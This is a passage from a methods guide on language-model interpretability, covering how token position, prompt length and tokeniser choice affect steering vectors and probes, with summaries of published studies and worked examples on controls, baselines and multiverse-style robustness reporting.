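Earlier work on the same concepts always used the closing token, which gives an average of 49.3%. The rule raises this to 78.2%. Always using the opening token would give 61.3%, and using the best single token for each class of concepts would give 73.5%, though this last figure is somewhat optimistic because the best tokens are chosen from the same results. Still, much of the gain seems to come from no longer using one token for every concept. The rule is much better than the best single token only for the experts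 class.

### Contrast prompts of unequal length

An early method, activation addition, needed two contrasting prompts with the same number of tokens. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the hidden states of one prompt from those of the other at every position, then added the resulting vectors to the hidden states at the first positions of the user's prompt. If the contrasting prompts differed in length, they padded the shorter one on the right with spaces. The model processes these spaces as ordinary text, but in a causal model they can't change the hidden states at earlier positions.

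Equal length does not mean that the words line up. One of their pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If every word is one token, the subtraction compares these tokens:

| Position | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I |
| 2 | talk | do |
| 3 | about | not |
| 4 | weddings | talk |
| 5 | constantly | about |
| 6 | space | weddings |
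| 7 | space | constantly |

At position 4 the difference adds a state at "weddings", and at position 6 it subtracts one. The steered model still talks about a wedding in the example that Turner and colleagues print, so a misaligned pair can work, but we can't tell from the example which of the seven differences was responsible. Changing the first sentence to "I really do talk about weddings constantly" would line up the last four words without padding, but it would also add emphasis.

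Contrastive activation addition avoids the problem by using closely matched prompts. According to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the two prompts in each pair differ by only one token, and the method averages the differences between their hidden states over hundreds of pairs. Each prompt is usually a question with two possible answers, followed by the letter of one of them, and the researcher reads the hidden state at that letter.

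The letter itself can still leave a trace. If "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour in a share p of the pairs, and the difference between the two letters' states is about the same for every question, the average contains

(2p − 1)(h_A − h_B)

The difference between the two answer letters cancels out of the steering vector when each letter is right half of the time. If one letter is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a fifth of that difference remains in the vector.

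These pairs also make it easy to detect when the states have been read one position too early. The two prompts are identical up to the letter, so the resulting vector is all zeros, apart from rounding. This check doesn't catch reading one position too late, because the states after the letter also differ.

Free-form prompts rarely have equal lengths. Reading both at the same template token compares tokens with the same role, but the amount of text before them still differs. If the states change roughly linearly with length, the difference of means is

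v = v_concept + bΔ

where Δ is the average difference in token count between the two sets and b is the change per token. More pairs reduce the random variation but leave bΔ as it is. In the study of 512 concepts, only one half of the prompts had a prefix, so those prompts were systematically longer. A neutral prefix with the same number of tokens in the other half would bring Δ to about zero. The researcher has to check this for every model, since two prefixes of equal length under one tokeniser can differ under another.

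### Separating prompt type from token position

Two steering vectors for the same behaviour can point in quite different directions. Random sampling, prompt wording and token position can all contribute. Padding can also change a refusal direction if the model processes it as text.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report figures that partly separate these causes. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. Each type uses a different combination of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer appended to the question. They read the state at the answer token in the four types with an appended answer, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer, in the other three.

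| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same prompt type, new sample of 200 to 500 examples | above 0.99 |
| Different types, all read at the answer token | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Different types, all read before the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling explains almost none of the variation once there are a few hundred examples. With only 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same prompt type vary so much that this variation hides the differences between types. The prompt type matters even when the position is the same, since similarities within each group are as low as 0.25 and 0.32. The lowest value, 0.07, must belong to a pair of vectors read at different positions.

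The two vectors may also come from different kinds of prompt, so the drop to 0.07 can't be attributed to position alone. For a cleaner comparison, one can append the answer to a single instruction and read the state both before the answer and at it. In a causal model, a single run gives both states, since the appended answer can't affect the state before it. Braun and colleagues suggest that the two vectors differ because choosing an answer and predicting the token after it require different computations.

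Vectors with low similarity still worked about equally well. Every prompt type moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best, although about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way. A difference in direction therefore doesn't necessarily make steering worse, but it is a bigger problem for studies that interpret the direction itself, for example by measuring its angle to the vector for another behaviour.

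### One vector, added 12 times or 18

Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens under one tokeniser and 18 under another, and the researcher adds the same αv at every prompt token. The model with the finer tokeniser receives 50% more additions for the same text.

The effect on the output may grow by less than 50%, because attention takes a weighted average. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over the edited prompt tokens and six unedited template tokens, the edited tokens receive 12/18 (67%) of its attention under the first tokeniser and 18/24 (75%) under the second. The contribution of v to that average then rises by 12.5%.

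If the researcher edits only one prompt token, the finer tokeniser weakens the effect instead. That token's share of the attention falls from 1/18 to 1/24, so its contribution falls by a quarter. These figures are only an illustration, because real attention is far from even and the edit can also change the attention weights. Still, a finer split can make the same α have a stronger or weaker effect, depending on which tokens the researcher edits.

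Published steering methods differ in which tokens they edit. In activation addition, the number of edits depends on the length of the contrast prompts. Contrastive activation addition edits every token after the prompt but none in it, so the number of edits grows with the length of the response. Akar added a vector for answering in German at all the template tokens between the user's message and the response, in four layers of Gemma 2 2B. At a strength of 2, the model answered 90% of 30 English prompts in German. The number of edited positions depends on the template. The additions at the four layers accumulate because each layer adds its output to the state it receives.

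### How much strength each position tolerates

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, show that the limit on steering strength depends strongly on which positions are edited. They computed difference-of-means vectors from the last prompt token and multiplied them by increasing factors. The limit is the smallest factor at which most outputs start to become incoherent, so usable strengths lie below it.

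| Edited tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

A factor of 10 is well below Gemma's limit if the researcher edits only the last prompt token, but twice the limit if they edit the whole prompt. To reproduce a result, a reader therefore needs to know which positions the researcher edited as well as the strength.

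Dividing by the number of edits doesn't make the factors comparable. With a prompt of 20 tokens and the study's maximum of 32 output tokens, the limit times the number of positions in Gemma is 100 for the whole prompt, 50 for its last token and about 1,600 for the output. The limit is the same for editing one token as for editing up to 32 output tokens, so it must depend on more than the number of positions.

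This may be because both these settings leave most of the prompt unedited, so the model can still use the original text. They also don't edit the first token, which often serves as the attention sink, whereas both settings with low limits do. Repeating the whole-prompt setting without editing the first token would test whether this matters. The limits are approximate, since Gao and colleagues chose round values and longer responses might break down at lower factors.

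Nor do the limits of 80 and 50 show that Llama is more robust than Gemma. The factor multiplies a different vector in each model, and both the vectors and the hidden states can differ in length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports strength relative to the hidden states:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

Here r is the average length of the unsteered states at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. An η of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical state. In Raj's tests on four models, η correlated closely with how much steering harmed general text prediction (rank correlation 0.82).

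The average r should leave out the first token. If the first token's state has length 1,000 and the other nine states in a ten-token text each have length 50, including it makes r 145 instead of 50, and η is then about a third of what it should be. η describes the edit at one position, so the researcher also has to report which positions they edited and how many.

### Controls for reading and adding

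A single run gives the states at every template token after the message, so building a vector from each of them takes little extra compute. The researcher can choose the best position using validation prompts and test it on different prompts, as Shnaidman and colleagues did. Reporting the results for all positions shows whether the finding depends on one of them. If steering fails at one token, the researcher should try the others before concluding that the model lacks a direction for the concept.

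In comparisons between models, the tokens should have matching roles even if their indices differ. Raj kept each model's own template, read the states at the answer and started steering where the response begins. Researchers can also keep the number of edits equal by adding the vector at one token with the same role in each model, such as the last one before the response. They can instead edit the same words in each model, but the number of edits then depends on the tokeniser.

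Adding random vectors of the same norm at the same positions shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the behaviour. Raj compared the steering vector in each of 109 settings with 20 such random vectors. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random ones had almost no effect. The effect was also close to zero for vectors computed from pairs with randomly swapped labels, and for random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did.

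These controls don't rule out an effect of tokenisation. If every positive prompt is two tokens longer than its partner, the real vector includes the difference those two tokens make. Random vectors don't include it, and swapping the labels at random mostly cancels it. The real vector could then beat every control even if its whole effect came from the extra tokens.

A better test is to steer with a vector built from the suspected artefact. The researcher takes pairs of prompts that have the same meaning and differ only in length, template or final token, computes the difference between their mean hidden states, and scales it to the norm of the steering vector. If adding this vector produces much of the same behaviour, the original contrast needs prompts of equal length or a matching template. Otherwise, the researcher can report the result with the intervention details, for example "η =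 0.2 at layer 14, added at every prompt token except the first, with a median of 17 edited positions per prompt (range 9 to 41)".

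## Comparing models that use different tokenisers

Suppose a probe for whether a noun is singular or plural reaches 91% accuracy in one released model and 84% in another. The models differ in their tokenisers, but also in their training data, architectures and training methods. We can't tell from the seven-point gap how much each difference contributed. The same problem applies to a similarity score between the two models, and to a steering vector that works in only one of them.

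The strongest way to isolate the tokeniser's effect is to train models that differ only in their tokenisers. Giving one model several splits of the same text takes less compute and keeps the weights constant, but it shows only how that model reacts. Researchers comparing released models have to match the items instead. Matching removes some effects of tokenisation, but differences in training data and architecture remain.

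### Fourteen models trained alike

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models from scratch, each with an existing tokeniser, such as that of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2. The models have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters excluding embeddings, and received English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi documents in the same order.

The models also share their random starting weights, since different starting weights lead to somewhat different models. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list, drew one random vector for each entry, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. If two tokenisers both contain "house", both models start with the same vector for it. Training then changes that vector differently in each model, because the tokens around "house" differ.

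The models still differ in size, because a larger vocabulary needs larger tables of vectors at the input and the output. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, as in Llama 3.2 1B, the two tables together hold about a billion numbers for Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and about a million for ByT5's 259. The model with Gemma's tokeniser therefore has about twice as many parameters in total as the one with ByT5's.

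Training models with different tokenisers on the same number of tokens also means training them on different amounts of text. Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model about 100 billion tokens, because the number of training steps strongly affects performance. That was 100 GB of text with ByT5's tokeniser and 477 GB with XGLM's.

The TokSuite benchmark consists of about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Native speakers took simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and altered them in realistic ways, for example with typos or missing accents. The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

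drop = (A_clean − A_altered) / A_clean

The table shows half of the tokenisers. Its last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the clean accuracy by one minus the drop.

| Tokeniser | Text in training | Clean accuracy | Relative drop | Altered accuracy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 100 GB | 80% | 0.22 | 62% |
| TokenMonster | 216 GB | 76% | 0.17 | 63% |
| Comma | 279 GB | 84% | 0.22 | 66% |
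| Tekken | 437 GB | 85% | 0.27 | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 | 452 GB | 87% | 0.26 | 64% |
| Gemma 2 | 471 GB | 86% | 0.26 | 64% |
| XGLM | 477 GB | 86% | 0.22 | 67% |

Altıntaş and colleagues highlight TokenMonster, which has the smallest drop even though its 32,000 tokens come from English text alone. They suggest that it splits the same word more consistently than other tokenisers. But its accuracy on the unaltered questions is the lowest of all 14, and its estimated accuracy on the altered questions is no better than average. Much of its apparent robustness may come from its low initial accuracy. Relative drops in probe accuracy can mislead in the same way, so reporting both accuracies is safer.

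A clearer effect appears with decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters. They caused an average drop of 0.53, but only 0.11 with XGLM's tokeniser, whose normaliser turns many of them into ordinary letters before the model receives them.

To check the effect of the training budget, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. The text came to 170 billion tokens with Comma's tokeniser and 100 billion with Gemma's. The four drops ranged from 0.22 to 0.26 with equal tokens and from 0.23 to 0.25 with equal text. Their overall level barely changed, but Comma had the smallest drop with equal tokens and Llama had the smallest with equal text.

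Random variation can explain such a change. Three models with Llama's tokeniser that differed only in their starting weights had drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenisers had drops within that range, so most of the differences between tokenisers are too small to interpret from one model each. Altıntaş and colleagues also argue that the tokeniser matters more than model size, because a model with seven billion parameters still had a drop of 0.22. But that is 0.04 less than the drop for the one-billion-parameter model, and the Llama and XGLM tokenisers also differ by 0.04.

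TokSuite measures only its models' answers, but the models are also well suited to a study of hidden states. They share an architecture and a document collection, so neither can cause a difference in probe accuracy between them. A researcher would still have to consider the unequal amounts of text and include several models with the same tokeniser to measure random variation.

### Tokeniser effects and random seeds

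Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers on text in 31 languages. The main comparison uses one 1.27-billion-parameter model per tokeniser, all trained on the same number of tokens with the same settings.

Their main measure is bits per byte, which describes how well a model predicts a text:

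BPB = −(1/B) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and B is the number of bytes in the text. Lower values are better. An average per token would depend on how finely the tokeniser splits the text, but the number of bytes is the same for every tokeniser.

In all 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between the 54 tokenisers than between models that differed only in random seed. Accuracy on a grammar test showed the same pattern in 21 of 24 languages. The estimate of seed variation comes from repeated runs with only five of the tokenisers.

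The spread between tokenisers also contains seed variation, because each tokeniser's result comes from one run. In terms of standard deviations,

s²_observed ≈ s²_tokeniser + s²_seed

If the tokeniser had no effect, the observed spread would exceed the seed variation in roughly half of the languages by chance. It exceeds the seed variation in all 31, which is good evidence of a tokeniser effect, even though the languages share the same models and so are not independent tests. The formula also applies to probes. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between tokenisers and 1.0 between seeds, the tokeniser accounts for a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

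The best tokeniser depended on the language, and 16 of the 54 tokenisers ranked first in at least one. The average agreement between two languages' rankings was 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Languages with less training data tended to be more sensitive to the choice of tokeniser (rank correlation −0.52). Meister and colleagues did not study hidden states, but if hidden states follow the same pattern, comparing tokenisers in English would be little help in predicting how they compare in Bengali.

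### Giving one model another split

Re-splitting words within one model is a good test of whether a probe relies on the split, but it does not show what the model would have learned with another tokeniser. If "hammer" was rarely split during training, the model may represent it poorly when it is split, even though a model trained with it always split may represent it well. The test can therefore overstate the effect of choosing a different tokeniser, and it can miss effects that arise during training.

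In a related experiment on outputs in TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues applied a published algorithm that converts a model's token probabilities into byte probabilities without retraining. The conversion made the model with Gemma's tokeniser less accurate on both clean and altered questions. Clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65% and, by the same rough estimate as in the table, accuracy on the altered questions fell from 64% to 54%. The relative drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17 only because accuracy fell more on the clean questions.

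### Separate tokenisers for input and output

A tokeniser determines both the tokens a model receives and the tokens it has to predict. TokSuite changes both together, so either could cause a difference between two of its models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

Small four-layer models were trained to add three-digit numbers. A number such as 347 was either one token or three, chosen independently for the question and the answer, which gave four kinds of model. All four shared one vocabulary, and only predictions in the answer counted towards the training loss.

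The main experiment reverses the digits of every number, so 347 + 231 = 578 becomes 743 + 132 = 875. The first digit of the answer is then the units digit, which doesn't depend on the others. At "=", a model that outputs one digit per token has to predict only the 8, which a random guess gets right one time in ten, while a model that outputs each number as a single token has to predict all three digits at once, which a random guess gets right one time in 1,000.

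Baeumel and colleagues then trained probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden states at "=". In the models that write single digits, linear probes could read the units digit but were close to chance for the other two. In the models that write whole numbers, all three digits became readable by the last layer, although the linear probes had some trouble with the units digit in one of these models. Whether the question contained digits or whole numbers made little difference.

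Accuracy depended less clearly on the output tokens. Baeumel and colleagues report similar training curves for models with the same output tokens. But among the models they selected for probing, those that answered in whole-number tokens scored 85.3% when the question also used whole-number tokens and 98.9% when it used digit tokens. The second score is close to those of the models that answered in digit tokens, 98.6% and 100%.

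A second experiment used the normal order, with the hundreds digit first. That digit can depend on later ones: in 347 + 281 = 628, the 6 includes a carry from the tens, so the model needs some information about the tens before it writes the first digit. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at "=" in the last layer, where chance is about 10%, for the two kinds of model that write single digits.

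| Question tokens | Second digit, backwards | Third digit, backwards | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 11% | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 18% | 69% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues take the increase as a sign that a model represents a later digit when it needs that digit for the current one. The input also has a large effect, since the two rows in the table have the same output tokens but differ by 40 points for the second digit. The evidence that hidden states follow the output side is therefore strongest for the backwards task, where the model doesn't have to look ahead.

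Llama 3's tokeniser splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Gemma 2's splits them into single digits. After "347+231=", both models have received the same characters, but the correct next token can be "578" for Llama and only "5" for Gemma. A probe for the tens digit at "=" may do better in Llama simply because that digit is part of Llama's next token, whereas Gemma outputs it one token later. Probing both models at the same input position doesn't remove this difference.

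One remedy is to decode each digit from the last state before the model outputs it. In Llama, this is the state at "=" for all three digits. In Gemma, it is the state at "=" for the hundreds digit and the state at "5" for the tens digit. The comparison then shows whether each model's state encodes a digit by the time the model must output it. But it no longer compares the models after the same text, because Gemma's input already includes part of the answer.

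Ordinary words could cause the same problem. Baeumel and colleagues give the example of "unbelievable", which may be one token or three, so just before it one model has to predict the whole word and another only "un". They expect their argument to apply to words too, but their evidence comes from addition in small models. Earlier work by Baeumel and others, on large released models, found a separate circuit for each of three digit positions in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one circuit in models with single-digit tokens. Those models differ in their input tokens as well as their output tokens, so this supports the argument only indirectly.

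### Matching tokens by character offsets

To compare two released models on the same text, a researcher needs to know which tokens from one model correspond to which tokens from the other. Many tokenisers can return character offsets, the positions in the original text where each token starts and ends. Researchers can use these to match tokens even when the tokenisers split the text differently.

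The table uses the DistilBERT example sentence, "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The second tokeniser is invented, and it keeps capital letters and attaches each space (␣) to the word that follows. Offsets count characters from 0 and exclude the end position, so 24–31 covers characters 24 to 30.

| Text | DistilBERT | Second tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| I've | i (0–1), ' (1–2), ve (2–4) | I (0–1), 've (1–4) |
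| been | been (5–9) | ␣been (4–9) |
| HuggingFace | hugging (24–31), ##face (31–35) | ␣Hug (23–27), ging (27–31), Face (31–35) |
| course | course (36–42) | ␣course (35–42) |

If both tokenisers keep the remaining words whole, each produces 14 tokens for the sentence, but equal counts don't mean that the positions match. The fourth token is "been" for DistilBERT and "␣waiting" for the second tokeniser, and the two lists don't line up again until the ninth token.

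It is better to match tokens by where they end, because the space often makes their start offsets differ by one. The second tokeniser shares 13 of DistilBERT's 14 end positions. The exceptions are DistilBERT's apostrophe, which ends at 2, and the second tokeniser's "␣Hug", which ends at 27.

For a word or phrase that covers characters s to e, the researcher collects every token whose own range, a to b, satisfies

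a < e and b > s

For "HuggingFace", s is 24 and e is 35, and the rule returns two tokens from DistilBERT and three from the second tokeniser. The researcher can average the hidden states of each set or use only the last token's state. Both last tokens end at character 35, so in two causal models their states would depend on the same text, apart from special tokens.

SuperBPE, one of the methods Meister and colleagues tested, can create tokens that contain several words. If "␣for␣a" is one token, the model has no state at the end of "for", so the researcher has to drop the item or move to the next shared end. Byte-level tokenisers can split one character into several tokens. In ByT5, a Farsi letter takes two tokens, and only the second completes it. When a normaliser changes the text, the researcher should check that the offsets refer to the original.

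### Words, spans and sentence ends

Comparisons usually use words as the shared items. Words give many data points per text, but the two models may split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so the choice of pooling affects the comparison. Character spans are more flexible because they can cover a name, a date or a line of code, and they also work in languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

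Comparing models' hidden states at the ends of sentences avoids most of the problems caused by tokenisers splitting words differently, because the full stop is usually a separate token. In a causal model, the hidden state at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, so it suits claims about sentences better than claims about individual words. However, there is only one such state per sentence, and some tokenisers join the full stop to a quotation mark or line break that follows it.

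A word list whose classes have balanced token counts under one tokeniser may be unbalanced under another. If a classifier that uses only token count separates the classes with 52% accuracy for the first model and 65% for the second, a probe could do better on the second model just because token count predicts the class better there. The researcher should therefore train this baseline separately for each model and report its accuracy next to the probe's.

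Words also work as shared items if each one is a single token in every model. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) used this check in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* when testing whether models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They compared language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with one another and with text-embedding models.

They measured agreement by nearest neighbours. For each word x, they found the ten most similar words in each model and calculated the share that the two lists have in common:

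overlap(x) = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / 10

They computed this within groups of 500 words, going from common words to rarer ones. Two unrelated models would agree on about 10/499, or 2%, of the neighbours, and this baseline is the same for every group because the groups are the same size.

Agreement was higher for common words. Rare words are usually split into more tokens, so the trend could have come from averaging over different numbers of tokens. But it persisted when Bangachev and colleagues kept only the words that are a single token in every model. They show this in plots without giving the size of the change.

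The check rules out differences in the number of pieces as the whole explanation. But it covers mostly common words, so it doesn't show how well the models would agree on a rare word such as "agrimony". A study of rare words would need words that both tokenisers split into the same number of pieces, which is harder to arrange because the pieces themselves still differ.

### Shuffled pairs and sentence length

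In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language, with separate vocabularies and training texts. For example, an English model processed English sentences and a German model processed their German translations. They used a shuffled baseline because the similarity score CKA can be high even for unrelated data.

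For the baseline, the sentences on one side were shuffled so that each English sentence was paired with one that was not its translation. The table gives the average CKA in the last layer across 36 language pairs, for sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts.

| States compared | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the sentence | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Average with more weight on later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
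| Average over each aligned word | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The low shuffled scores show that the models' architecture and the general properties of their states can't explain the high scores for translations. Each language pair also needs its own baseline, because the shuffled scores differ between pairs. In the middle layer, translations scored 0.81 for English and Amharic and 0.80 for English and Uzbek, but the shuffled scores were 0.41 and 0.25. The Amharic pair therefore rose only 0.40 above its baseline, compared with 0.55 for the Uzbek pair.

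Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects only the match in meaning. However, shuffling also breaks the match in length. A long English sentence usually has a long German translation, but its shuffled partner can have any length. If the hidden states carry information about length, translations will score higher for that reason as well.

A token-count baseline shows how large this effect could be. If each sentence's only feature is its number of tokens, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two models' counts:

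CKA(n_A, n_B) = r²

If the token counts of sentences and their translations correlate at 0.9, the score is 0.81 without any information about meaning, and shuffling the pairs brings it close to zero. This is an extreme case, because real hidden states contain much more than length, but it shows that a large gap between matched and shuffled pairs does not rule out length as the explanation.

The very large state of the first token probably doesn't cause such an effect. The weighted average gives that token much less influence, yet the score for translations rose from 0.72 to 0.78. The later tokens could still contain other traces of length.

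As with averaged cosines, a better baseline would swap each sentence only with others that have similar token counts in both models. Length would explain little of the gap if the score stayed near 0.17, but could explain most of it if the score rose to 0.6. A baseline for words can similarly swap each word only with others that match its number of pieces in each model.

Zhou and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on CKA. They used translated sentences to find a rotation W that brings one model's states X as close as possible to the other's states Y:

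minimise ‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

A rotation can't change the distances between hidden states, so it can only line up a structure that both models already have. The researchers then took a hidden state from the English model as it processed a question about a country's capital, rotated it and substituted it for a state in the German model. In most cases, the German model then gave the English model's answer. Sentence length can't explain this, because the number of tokens doesn't identify a particular city.

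## Testing and reporting how much a result depends on preprocessing

After finishing an analysis, a researcher can test how much the result depends on preprocessing. Checks with a known correct answer come first, because a failure means the code or data contain an error, and results from faulty code are no help in comparing settings. For choices with no single right answer, such as the length limit, the researcher then repeats the analysis with several reasonable settings and reports how the result changes.

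### Checks with a known answer

Three checks catch many of the errors that can invalidate everything else:

1. Run the padding-equivalence test on the final code, with the batch size and padded lengths of the study. Every text should pass.
2. Count the identical inputs with different labels before and after truncation. The count should not rise.
3. Record which document, conversation or question each item comes from, and count the sources that occur in both the training and the test data. The count should be zero.

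The effect of failing the third check is hard to predict. In Kirin's study of preferences, overlap between training and test data raised a probe's accuracy by over 20 points. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes that predict how a model reacts to a disturbance in its chain of thought. Keeping all continuations of the same question on one side of the split changed these probes' accuracy by less than two points.

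A comparison between two settings also needs the same items in both. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that, after a correction to the code that sampled features from sparse autoencoders, the analysis kept reading the old files. It therefore compared two samples that had only 7 of 240 features in common, and the difference between them looked like an effect of using more text. The code now stops if two files share fewer than 80% of their features.

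A randomly initialised copy of the model is another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and other methods can give plausible results even on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still reflect which tokens it received and how many. Running the whole analysis on the copy therefore shows how much a probe can get from the tokenised text alone.

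### Varying the other choices

Statisticians call the next step a multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 proposal by Steegen and colleagues to repeat an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices can produce. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this method to a published study, and only a small number of the alternative analyses led to a similar outcome.

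A full grid of settings grows quickly. If choice i has kᵢ options, the two approaches need

full grid: k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × …

one change at a time: 1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1)

Testing every combination of three length limits, two truncation sides, three pooling methods and two templates takes 36 analyses, while changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes 7, including the baseline. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports 960 combinations for a single text-analysis study.

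Changing one choice at a time can miss interactions. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found one between batch size and learning rate in its study of neural network generalisation. In preprocessing, the length limit and the side cut clearly interact, since the side makes no difference to a text that fits within the limit. Testing every combination of just these two takes six analyses, and the alternative pooling methods and template add three more, for a total of nine, which is usually enough. Only defensible settings should be included, so a run without an attention mask should be corrected rather than counted as an alternative.

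*IPMAN* distinguishes between examining the range of results and identifying which choices change them. Researchers should report both, since readers can't tell from the range alone which setting to worry about. A specification curve, described in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), plots all results in order and shows the choices behind each. For nine results, a table works as well. Both the range and the share of settings that support a claim depend on which settings the researcher included, so the range is not a confidence interval and the share is not a probability.

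Token position can change a result considerably. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first used the hidden state at the line break that ends Qwen3's chat template, then switched to the last token of the answer text. The best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the steering vector became nearly 12 times as long. The 93% accuracy suggests that the states at the line break contained much of the same information, although the study describes the first vector as essentially noise. At the last answer token, the probe may also detect the token itself, so the higher accuracy isn't necessarily better evidence.

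Sometimes a method determines which token is analysed without the researcher noticing. To measure how much an autoencoder feature matters, researchers often switch it off at the token where it is most active and record how the model's predictions change. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, and any two of them matched on that token for only 13.9% of the features. Differences between autoencoders in a feature's measured effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each used its own token, and almost none when all six used the same one. In Gemma 3 1B, using the same token reduced this share from 11.9% to 2.4%. Using more data didn't improve the match between tokens in Gemma 2, which fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536.

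### A gap of four points between two models

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains probes on two models, A and B, to predict whether a customer's email asks for a refund, and tests them on the same 2,000 emails. Most customers put the request at the end. When only the first 256 tokens of each email are kept, A's probe is right for 88% of the emails and B's for 84%.

B's tokeniser splits text more finely, so it truncates 40% of the emails, while A's truncates 15%. Every email that A's tokeniser truncates is also too long for B's.

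Because both probes classify the same emails, the interval for the gap should be paired. If only A's probe is right on n_A of the N emails, and only B's on n_B, the gap and its standard error are

d = (n_A − n_B) / N

SE = √( ((n_A + n_B)/N − d²) / N )

and the 95% interval is about d ± 1.96 SE. In the table, the researcher has trained new probes for each combination of limit and side. The second, third and fourth rows divide the emails of the first row into groups.

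| Setting | Emails | Only A right | Only B right | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, end cut | 2,000 | 180 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| – neither tokeniser truncates | 1,200 | 63 | 57 | 0.5 | −1.3 to 2.3 |
| – only B's truncates | 500 | 95 | 25 | 14.0 | 9.9 to 18.1 |
| – both truncate | 300 | 22 | 18 | 1.3 | −2.8 to 5.5 |
| 512 tokens, end cut | 2,000 | 140 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
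| 1,024 tokens, end cut | 2,000 | 103 | 97 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 |
| 256 tokens, start cut | 2,000 | 110 | 100 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |

At 256 tokens, A's probe gets 80 more emails right than B's, and 70 of these come from the 500 emails that only B's tokeniser truncates. On the emails that neither truncates, the gap nearly disappears. These emails are short, so this result is weak evidence about long ones. But the gap is also close to zero at 1,024 tokens, where B's tokeniser truncates only 1% of the emails and A's truncates none. Cutting the start of the emails instead of the end shrinks the gap nearly as much, which suggests that B's probe did worse because truncation had removed the refund requests.

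The gap's interval can exclude zero at one limit and include it at the other without proving that the gap changed. To test the change directly, the researcher can draw 2,000 emails at random with replacement, compute the difference between the gaps at the two limits, and repeat this many times. If the gap shrinks by 3.7 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, and the middle 95% of the repeated draws give a shrinkage of 1.9 to 5.5 points, the limit clearly matters.

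The researcher can still conclude that a probe on A classifies more emails correctly than one on B when emails are cut at the end to fit a 256-token limit. This is useful to anyone who has to work with that limit. The results give no good evidence that A's hidden states represent refund requests better than B's. They don't show that the models are equal either, since the interval at 1,024 tokens includes advantages of up to 1.7 points for A and up to 1.1 for B.

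These intervals reflect only the random choice of test emails. Training the probes on several different samples would show how much the gap also varies with the choice of training data. If some customers wrote several emails, the random draws should select customers instead of single emails.

### Fixing the settings before seeing the test results

If a researcher tries nine settings and reports the one with the largest gap, chance differences can look like findings. For two equally good models and nine independent tests, the probability that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is

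1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

Settings applied to the same texts are not independent, so the true probability is lower, but it is still above 5%. Before looking at the test results, the researcher should therefore write down the main setting, the alternatives and the size of change that would matter. That size can be based on measurement noise. Wang and colleagues, for example, flagged truncation only where its estimated effect reached 0.04, because smaller shifts were within the noise of their scores.

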